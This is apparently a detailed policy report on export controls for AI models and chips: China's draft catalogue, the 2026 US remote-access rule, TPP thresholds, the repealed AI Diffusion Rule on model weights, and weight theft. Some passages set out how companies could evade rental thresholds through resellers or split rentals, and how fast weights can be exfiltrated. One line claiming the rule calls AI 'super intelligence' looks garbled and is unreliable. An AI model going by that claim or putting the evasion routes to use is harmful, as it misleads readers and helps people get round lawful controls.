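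The draft also classifies models by their training data. For models that companies offer as services, it would prohibit exports of those trained on China's "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data", a broad legal category of information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, explains that the licence requirement would apply even if the data never left China. A model would be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it met other safeguards. A foreign buyer could hardly check this from the weights, so enforcement would depend on the developer's records.

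Like the Wassenaar negotiators, the ministries had to deal with tools that both attackers and defenders use. They proposed to ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code, but to require only a licence for AI that exceeds set performance levels in finding software flaws.

For a restricted model, the method of delivery would make a large difference:

| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
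|---|---|
| They use it through a website, app or programming interface | No export licence |
| They run a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence |
| They receive the weights and run them on their own servers | Licence |
| The Chinese developer runs it for them on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The developer publishes the weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
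| They download weights that are already public | No export licence |

The Commerce Ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, according to the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. By that test, a customer who sends questions to a model in China gets answers but not the technology. This approach is narrower than the US Commerce Department's in June 2026, when it restricted the use of Anthropic's hosted models. The ministry has not defined a "lightweight" version in detail. Its exemption for online use refers to restricted models, so it may not cover an online service that uses a prohibited model.

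### Permission to publish weights

The ministries have not banned open-weight releases. The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for making restricted AI technology open source. The developer of a restricted model would therefore need permission to publish it, as Defense Distributed did for its gun files under the ITAR. However, the Commerce Ministry promises to grant that permission almost as soon as a company files.

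From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any technology in the draft, including in deals already under way. They have to judge for themselves whether the draft covers their technology. They must register if they sell the technology, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. Registering a change of control could alert the ministry to a purchase like Meta's before it closes.

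Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which relays a state broadcaster's social media account. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system is painless, but the releases are at least evidence that registration has not worked as a ban. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new entries as a proposal on 3 December.

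Chinese officials have reasons to hesitate before restricting the country's open-weight models. These models have won users around the world, and the National Law Review places them only months behind the leading American ones. In July, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against focusing only on the call for open source. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is letting the releases continue while making clear that it could stop them.

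Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that China could constrain open models only before developers release them, since copies of published weights would remain online. A requirement to file before publication gives officials a chance to intervene while the developer still has the only copy. Outsiders might not notice such an intervention. Alibaba kept its best model closed in 2026, apparently for business reasons, and a company acting under official pressure could give the same explanation.

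## Cloud computing: from an unregulated service to a licence for remote access

Cloud companies rent out processors, storage and software over a network. In 2009 BIS advised that a customer who rents only processing power receives nothing that the EAR control. China's draft catalogue takes much the same view of online AI models. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

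### Why renting a computer was not an export

BIS set out its original position in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter that answers a company's question about the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's conclusion that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The customer sends in data and gets back results, while the computer stays where it is.

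The opinion had limits. Sending the customer a program to install was still an ordinary export of software. American providers also remained subject to section 744.6, so they could not knowingly rent out a computer for designing a foreign missile.

Cloud customers sometimes store controlled files on a provider's servers. Suppose the Ohio toolmaker uploads its production drawings to a server in Singapore. BIS considered the customer in such a case, not the provider, to be the exporter, because the provider did not receive the main benefit of the transfer.

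In January 2011 BIS applied this reasoning to foreign nationals who maintained a provider's servers in the United States and might see customers' files. The provider did not need deemed export licences for them, since it was not the exporter of the files. The toolmaker could still be responsible if a foreign administrator read its drawings. A third opinion, in November 2014, covered software that customers use on a provider's servers without downloading it. A foreign engineer could run a controlled design program through her browser without a licence, even if sending her a copy would have required one.

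### Encrypted files in foreign data centres

Cloud companies copy files between data centres to speed up access and guard against failures. The Ohio firm could therefore have become an exporter without knowing it, when its provider backed up the drawings in another country. In June 2016 BIS published a rule, in force from that September, under which sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if it meets three conditions:

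- The file stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least as effective.
- The sender does not intentionally store the file in Russia or another country under a US arms embargo.

A similar State Department rule for ITAR technical data took effect in March 2020. A sender who does not use the federal standard must use encryption at least as strong as the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 128-bit key. In the 1990s, Netscape could not freely export a browser with keys of that length. The rule does not cover files that someone intentionally sends to a person in Russia or an embargoed country, or files sent from those countries.

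Both departments stopped treating moving an encrypted file as an export, but giving a foreign person the decryption key still requires the same permission as giving them the drawings in the file.

The rules work well for storage and e-mail but less well for computing. If the Ohio firm uses a server in Singapore to simulate the stresses on a machine part, the server usually has to decrypt the drawings first. The provider's system then holds readable data abroad, so the file is no longer encrypted from end to end and the firm may need a licence.

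### Restricted chips for rent

The 2009 opinion became much more important after the October 2022 controls on China, which covered chips for training advanced AI models, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. A Chinese company that could not buy these chips could still use them by renting time in a data centre elsewhere. Renting is nearly as good as owning for training a model, because the customer can download the finished weights.

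According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Import figures do not show who used the chips. Some served local customers, and smugglers probably took others into China.

Press investigations give better evidence that Chinese organisations rent restricted American chips. In August 2024 Reuters reported that tender documents showed at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training a model on about 300 rented servers with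 Nvidia chips. That November the *Journal* reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.

These cases show that the route worked at quite different scales, but they do not show how much of China's AI development depended on it. The companies also did not necessarily break the rules as most lawyers then understood them.

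### Customer checks and a stalled bill

Commerce first proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers and two presidential orders, not on ECRA. It would not have barred ordinary Chinese customers from renting chips or covered foreign cloud companies unless they resold American services. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version.

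A year later, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set conditions for approved foreign data centres. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, these conditions did not prohibit customers from renting computing power for inference (running a trained model). They would have become stricter only if the government imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

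Congress meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Remote access would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate's companion bill is S. 3519. WilmerHale noted on 18 November that the act had still not become law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

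BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published three days after the House vote, opened a path for licensed sales of some advanced chips to China itself. One of its conditions requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Another caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. The screening condition relies on Chinese data centres to turn away customers such as Chinese military bodies, and American officials would find it hard to check whether they do.

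### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue it.

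Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists several security reasons BIS gave for the rule, namely that advanced computing could be used to develop weapons of mass destruction faster, attack critical infrastructure and upset military balances.

The central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the sender knows that they are destined for a data centre that provides or will provide a certain amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS will review applications case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access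 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Whether a customer is a restricted company depends on where its parent is based, not where the customer itself is located. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing parent is restricted, but a French company's office in Beijing is not.

BIS also applies the rule to chips already installed. It treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips lawfully for local customers would need a licence before renting enough of them to a Chinese company. The exporter must warn recipients about this when it ships chips without a licence. A foreign server maker cannot avoid the rule by showing that American parts make up only a small share of its product's value, although the EAR allow this argument for many other goods.

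National Law Review points out that the new section does not by its terms cover renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent chips in Virginia without a licence, even though a Malaysian data centre would need one to rent it the same chips. BIS may worry less about American facilities because US officials can more easily investigate them, but the difference in treatment is hard to explain if the main danger is what the customer computes.

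### What 12 million TPP buys

The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed. To calculate it, an exporter multiplies the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by two and then by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

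2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The limit of 12 million divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832 is 757.96, so a restricted company can have access to at most 757 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200 chips are enough to exceed the limit.

If each of the 300 rented servers in Malaysia held eight H100s, their total was about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about 83 million TPP at the B200's rating. Shenzhen University's small account would probably have been far below the threshold.

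The limit is low for companies that build the largest models, but it still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek reported that fully training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same speed per chip, 757 H100s would finish that training in about five months. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company import more than twice as much computing power, 26.9 million TPP, each year without a licence.

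TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing, so a customer could rent 757 chips for three years and stay under the limit, but renting 758 for a week would exceed it.

BIS adds together the computing power at "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that these are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. If one operator lets a Chinese company use 500 H100s in Malaysia and 300 in Indonesia as a single system, the total of 800 exceeds the threshold.

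It is less clear whether chips rented to separate customers count together toward the limit. If a data centre rents 400 H100s each to two unrelated Chinese companies, each rental is well below the limit but the total is above it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule. A cautious operator would add the rentals together, because section 744.24 refers to access for "companies" and the operator bears the risk of being wrong.

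### Customers who work for someone else

A restricted company could ask a company elsewhere to rent the chips and train a model for it. BIS addresses this in the rule's preamble. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement also applies if the sender has reason to know that the data centre serves an unrestricted customer that does any of three things for a company from a D:5 country:

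- It trains AI models for the company.
- It takes part in training them.
- It provides AI models to the company.

The rule refers to AI, including ordinary AI systems, as "super intelligence", or SI. The third item is much broader than the first two. For example, a Singaporean software firm might rent 1,000 H100s to run a translation model and have a Chinese airline among its many customers. Read literally, the preamble could cover the data centre that serves this firm. BIS might count only the computing power that the firm uses for the airline, which could be tiny, but the law firms' summaries give no method for measuring it.

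Under BIS's one exception, a data centre can provide computing power to a restricted company for a "commercial recommender system" without a licence if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must exist only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. ByteDance could therefore use chips in Malaysia to train the software that ranks TikTok videos, but would need a licence to train a chatbot there above the threshold. Greenberg Traurig notes that a recommender loses the exception if it also generates new text, images or software.

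The exception covers a large commercial use that seems less dangerous than a general-purpose model, but the same chips can handle both. An operator that can see only how heavily its processors are used may be unable to tell which one a customer is running.

### Ninety days to get a licence

Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they would face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the data centre must have the licence by then, not merely have applied. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so an operator that spends its first month checking its customers' ownership may miss the deadline.

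The rule does not define "significant", although BIS appears to mean more than 12 million TPP. Lawyers at WilmerHale add that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. This matters because an operator that buys no new chips and changes no customer's service does not obviously make an export, reexport or transfer.

The rule gives BIS another way to limit supply in the countries where it most fears diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then send BIS monthly reports on the buyers, products and quantities. BIS can therefore review many shipments before foreign data centres can rent out the chips.

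### A new reading of an old rule

BIS also reinterpreted a control from October 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a licence for advanced chips that go to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. In the preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, BIS states that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to restricted companies that receive the chips. BIS says it also covers those that buy chips through others or remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power.

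The two controls can produce different results, as these examples of foreign data centres show. In each example, the seller knew about the rental when it shipped the chips, and the other customers have no connection to a restricted company.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Licence under the older control, as BIS now reads it? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
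| 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |

The older control has no minimum size, so on BIS's reading it could have applied to many small rentals since 2023. BIS advised anyone who had violated it to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

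The older text gives some support to both sides. "For an entity" is broad enough to include a customer, and a data centre built for one Chinese tenant is arguably "for" that tenant. But the example in the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a Chinese cloud or server company located abroad, which owns or operates the chips rather than merely renting them. Companies could also cite the 2009 opinion, which BIS had not withdrawn.

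On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for restricted companies, but told genuine data centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. The assurance applied only to operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, so it did not expressly approve rental to Chinese companies. Even so, BIS would have trouble proving that an operator wilfully broke the rule, because it had not yet explained how the rule applied to rental. Civil penalties do not generally require proof of wilfulness, so operators could still face them.

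### Whether Congress gave BIS this power

BIS has a reasonably strong argument for requiring a licence when someone ships new chips. ECRA lets it control exports, and BIS has long based licence requirements on how an item will be used. A seller who knows its chips will serve a Chinese company is much like an exporter who knows an uncontrolled lathe will go to a missile programme.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. ECRA defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, and BIS can argue that renting the chips to a new kind of customer is such a change. The operator can answer that it is still the end user and still uses the chips to sell computing power. On that view, BIS is regulating a service, which ECRA allows only for certain activities of US persons, so its power would not extend to a Malaysian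 company renting chips to a Chinese retailer.

BIS's own conduct weakens its position. For seventeen years it had told companies that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. This evidence is not decisive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. The failure of one bill also proves little about what an earlier Congress meant in 2018.

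A court may not settle the question soon. ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary court review, so an operator would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers, or raise the point as a defence against a penalty. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* would help the operator, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But most operators need to keep buying American chips and have little reason to sue the agency that licenses them. BIS can therefore get many operators to comply even if part of the rule would fail in court.

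### Seeing through resellers

A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker and then to a data centre. The data centre may sell computing capacity to a cloud company, which sells it to a reseller. The final customer may be a new company in Singapore with a shareholder in Shenzhen. Each seller usually knows its own customer but little about that customer's buyers.

BIS deals with this through a note to section 744.24, which requires a supplier to get enough information from a foreign data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier is therefore better off losing the sale than accepting a data centre's claim that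 its customer list is confidential.

The presumption should stop sellers from avoiding awkward questions, but it is less effective against false answers. A reseller can hide its customer behind another company, much as Cadence's customer used an alias. If the data centre's records look complete and nothing else seems suspicious, the chip seller will have a good argument that it did not know.

Operators have better information than chip sellers because they can see how many chips each account uses, for how long, who pays and where people log in. If the customer is a reseller, however, those records may cover only the reseller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts to make customers disclose whom they serve. Those terms would give operators a right to ask and a reason to end the contract, but an operator in Jakarta would still have no easy way to verify a shareholder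 register in the British Virgin Islands.

A restricted company could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. This would give it 3,500 chips without exceeding the threshold at any one data centre, as long as the sites were not linked and it used no more than half of any of them. The arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work better for training several smaller models or serving a finished model to users. No operator would see the whole arrangement, so BIS would have to combine their records to find it.

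Foreign governments can obtain some of those records more easily than BIS can. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia and its neighbours therefore have an incentive to help, but they also gain investment and jobs from the data centres they would have to investigate.

If an operator discovers a prohibited customer, it can end the customer's access at once by closing the account, which nobody could do with a smuggled chip. The customer loses the computing power but keeps any model weights it has already downloaded. The November rule does not restrict those weights as a listed item, because BIS removed model weights from the control list in the same document.

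## Model weights on the control list: the rule of January 2025 and its repeal

In January 2025, BIS added ECCN 4E091, an entry for the unpublished weights of advanced AI models, to the Commerce Control List. It never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026.

### An earlier control on satellite-image software

Five years earlier, BIS had imposed controls on one narrow kind of AI software, used to analyse satellite and aerial images. From 6 January 2020, exporters needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada. The entry, 0D521, covered only software specially designed to do four things: let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface; adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and orientation; train a particular type of neural network on them; and use the network to find the object in other images.

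BIS used a temporary entry that lasts one year, which let it act at once while it sought agreement from other exporting countries. It renewed the entry twice, to January 2023. The Wassenaar members do not appear to have adopted the control, and the American entry seems to have lapsed without a permanent replacement.

A developer could avoid 0D521 by leaving out one of the four features. BIS instead based the 4E091 threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, regardless of the model's purpose.

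### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, explains why the agency chose to control weights. Model architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, but producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the control list entry did not necessarily cover the architecture or other code.

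The entry applied to closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A common estimate of that number multiplies a model's parameters by the pieces of text (tokens) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. H100 chips running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would need about 70 million chip-hours to perform that many operations, 25 times what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. A foreign data centre can now rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without exceeding BIS's threshold, but those chips would take more than ten years to complete the training.

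Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes 10^26 operations as roughly double the amount used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry initially covered no models. But in February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimated had taken several times 10^26 operations to train.

BIS chose not to set a lower threshold because weaker models were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers. It called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. Computing power is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of what a model can do. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a huge translation model. The definition of operations included fine-tuning but excluded the collection and curation of training data.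 A developer that used one model to write training material for another could therefore have argued that much of the work did not count.

### Who could receive the weights

The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, including close allies. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights through even a single leak would have permanent access to the model's abilities.

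A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, removed most of the burden for companies based in the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Israel, India, Singapore and some NATO members, including Poland, were not on the list.

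The location of a company's headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, mattered more than the location of the server:

| Recipient of covered weights | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| German company, storing them in Germany | Licence exception, with security conditions |
| American company, storing them in India | Licence exception, with security conditions |
| Indian company, storing them in India | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
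| Indian company's subsidiary in Germany | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| American company, storing them in China | Licence, with no exception available |
| Indian company using the model through an online interface | No new restriction |

One passage of BIS's explanation of the rule applies the presumption of denial to every application, but another describes a presumption of approval for the favoured countries. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applies the presumption of denial only to recipients based outside those countries.

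BIS placed weights in group E, which covers technology, so the deemed export rule applied. But it waived the licence requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian AI company could have worked with its weights without a licence under this entry, but a visitor could have needed one.

### Models trained abroad on controlled chips

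BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, which treated a data centre with controlled chips as a plant and the weights trained there as its product. If a French company had trained a closed model in Paris with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s, the weights would have been subject to the EAR even if no American had worked on them. The company would have needed an American licence to sell them to a bank in Mumbai, and BIS would have presumed against granting it.

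The rule covered such weights wherever they were sent, even after fine-tuning on uncontrolled chips. It did not cover a model trained entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction. BIS would also have had trouble telling which chips a foreign developer had used, since weights contain no record of the hardware that produced them.

Cloud companies in the United States were separately warned that if they helped a customer based outside the favoured countries train a covered model, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, or they would risk aiding a violation. The warning did not require a licence for the computing itself.

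### Security conditions for storage abroad

To use the exception, exporters had to ensure that recipients stored the weights in a facility that met three groups of conditions, which were due to apply from 15 January 2026:

- The facility had to meet the US government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with an annual outside audit. It could have no windows in the server area, and needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
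- The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, log their use, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection.
- The operator had to vet people with unescorted access, exclude anyone who had worked for the government or military of an arms-embargoed country, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights.

Under the limits on data flow, if someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to replace that connection with a narrow, closely reviewed interface. Extracting a two-terabyte file in six months requires about 127 kilobytes a second. A chatbot that sends each user 400 bytes of text a second would exceed that rate with about 320 simultaneous users. An operator therefore cannot tell theft from ordinary use of a popular service by volume alone, which is presumably why BIS also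 required the operator to restrict what could pass through the interface.

These conditions were probably the most useful part of the control. A developer rarely wants to give its best weights to another company, but it may want copies in foreign data centres to serve customers there. The rule would have allowed such copies in return for better security.

### Three exclusions, worked through

The first exclusion was for published weights, which a developer could post without a licence. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that the benefits of open models, including for safety researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks for now.

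The second exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open one, because no one would have reason to steal them. Officials had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, with capability judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. Developers could classify their own models using government guidance, or ask BIS to do it.

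The third exclusion covered models made by further training an open model. In its explanation of the rule, BIS set the limit on added training at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the estimate used for the second exclusion, whichever is higher. But ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* and Perkins Coie both give the fixed amount as 2.5 × 10^25, and Perkins Coie calculates the 25% from the model's total training rather than that estimate. A company near the limit would have had to ask BIS which version was correct.

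Using the figures in BIS's explanation, the limits move as follows:

| Operations needed to match the best published model | Closed models controlled from | Training a company could add to a published model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

Suppose the best published model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a company downloads it. If the company adds 10^25 operations of its own training, it can export the result freely. If it adds 6 × 10^25, the total is 1.8 × 10^26 and the new weights need a licence. If a rival then publishes a better model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the company's model is below that figure and its weights no longer need a licence.

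The rival model could be Chinese, so a laboratory in Hangzhou, for example, could have ended American controls on a whole group of American models by releasing one of its own. BIS intended this because it saw no point in controlling a model when a better substitute was free. It expected increasingly powerful models to keep arriving from abroad and wanted to control only models more powerful than those.

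But the exclusion depended on operations, and some developers need fewer than others to train an equally good model. BIS did not settle whether "the number needed" meant the operations a model's own developer had used or those a typical developer would need. If an efficient laboratory had published an excellent model trained with only 10^25 operations, the first reading would have left the threshold at 10^26, and BIS would have continued to control closed models no better than the published one. Under the second reading, the threshold would have moved.

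An aggregate of benchmarks could also hide large differences in particular abilities. A closed model might score slightly below the best open model overall but be far better at breaking into computers, and the exclusion could still have exempted it from the controls.

### Non-enforcement in May 2025, repeal in November 2026

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. Many accounts give May 2025 as the date of the rescission itself.

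The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and eventually replace it. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". That criticism applies more to the chip quotas and approval schemes than to the weights entry, which affected few companies.

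In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May announcement was itself a rule, which BIS would have had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO found the planned repeal was not yet a final action, because BIS had not taken the steps needed to remove the January rule, but that the instruction not to enforce the January rule did count as a rule. BIS had not submitted that instruction to Congress.

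In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*). Miller & Chevalier found that in mid-2026 BIS still expected to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. BIS formally repealed it seven weeks after that date.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November and states that the rule "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight list the weights entry, its foreign direct product rule and the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception among the provisions removed.

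From 15 May 2025 until that day, a developer that sent covered weights to India was breaking a published regulation that officials had promised not to enforce. A later administration could in theory have enforced it, but the government's announcement would have given the developer a good defence. Because BIS never enforced the entry, there is no record of licence decisions or penalties to show how well it would have worked.

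### A two-terabyte file

The easier model weights are to move, the harder such a control would be to enforce. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. The weights can often be compressed to four bits per parameter with a modest loss of quality, which reduces the file to half a terabyte.

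| Connection speed | Two terabytes | Half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

These times assume the sender can use the full connection. If a company limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, transferring the larger file would take about six months, giving its security staff time to notice. Such a limit would not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

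A thief also needs chips to run the model. Two terabytes of weights fill the memory of at least 25 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. If the weights are compressed to four bits each, seven H100s are enough, so one standard eight-chip server could run the model for a small group. Chip controls can make it hard to serve a stolen model to millions of customers, but they can do little to stop a military laboratory from using it.

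### Leaks and theft

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023, when far fewer people considered them sensitive. In February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files totaled about 220 gigabytes, which takes half an hour to transfer at one gigabit per second.

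Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Within days a programmer had adapted the smallest model to run on a laptop. Meta had chosen who could have access but could not stop an approved recipient from passing the file on. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

The LLaMA leak shows that weights can barely be recalled once they are out, but it is weak evidence of how likely closed models are to leak. Meta had sent the weights to many outsiders, while developers of the leading closed models try to keep theirs on a small number of systems. In 2025, BIS assessed that developers closely guarded the most advanced closed weights.

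*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines how closely held weights might be stolen. It identifies 38 types of attack, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and describes five levels of security. The researchers thought that withstanding the most capable states would require advances that were not yet available. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 with measures that included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. It did not claim that these measures would defeat the most sophisticated state attackers.

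Export licensing can affect the theft of model weights only indirectly, because spies do not apply for licences. It can reduce the number of copies and make companies protect those they send abroad. The conditions in 4E091 also left a large gap because they applied only to exported weights. A developer that kept its weights in a data centre in Virginia did not have to meet them, although a foreign intelligence service could try to break in there too.

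### How close the substitutes are

A control on American weights becomes less useful as people elsewhere get equally good models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The two estimates cover different models and periods, so they are not interchangeable.

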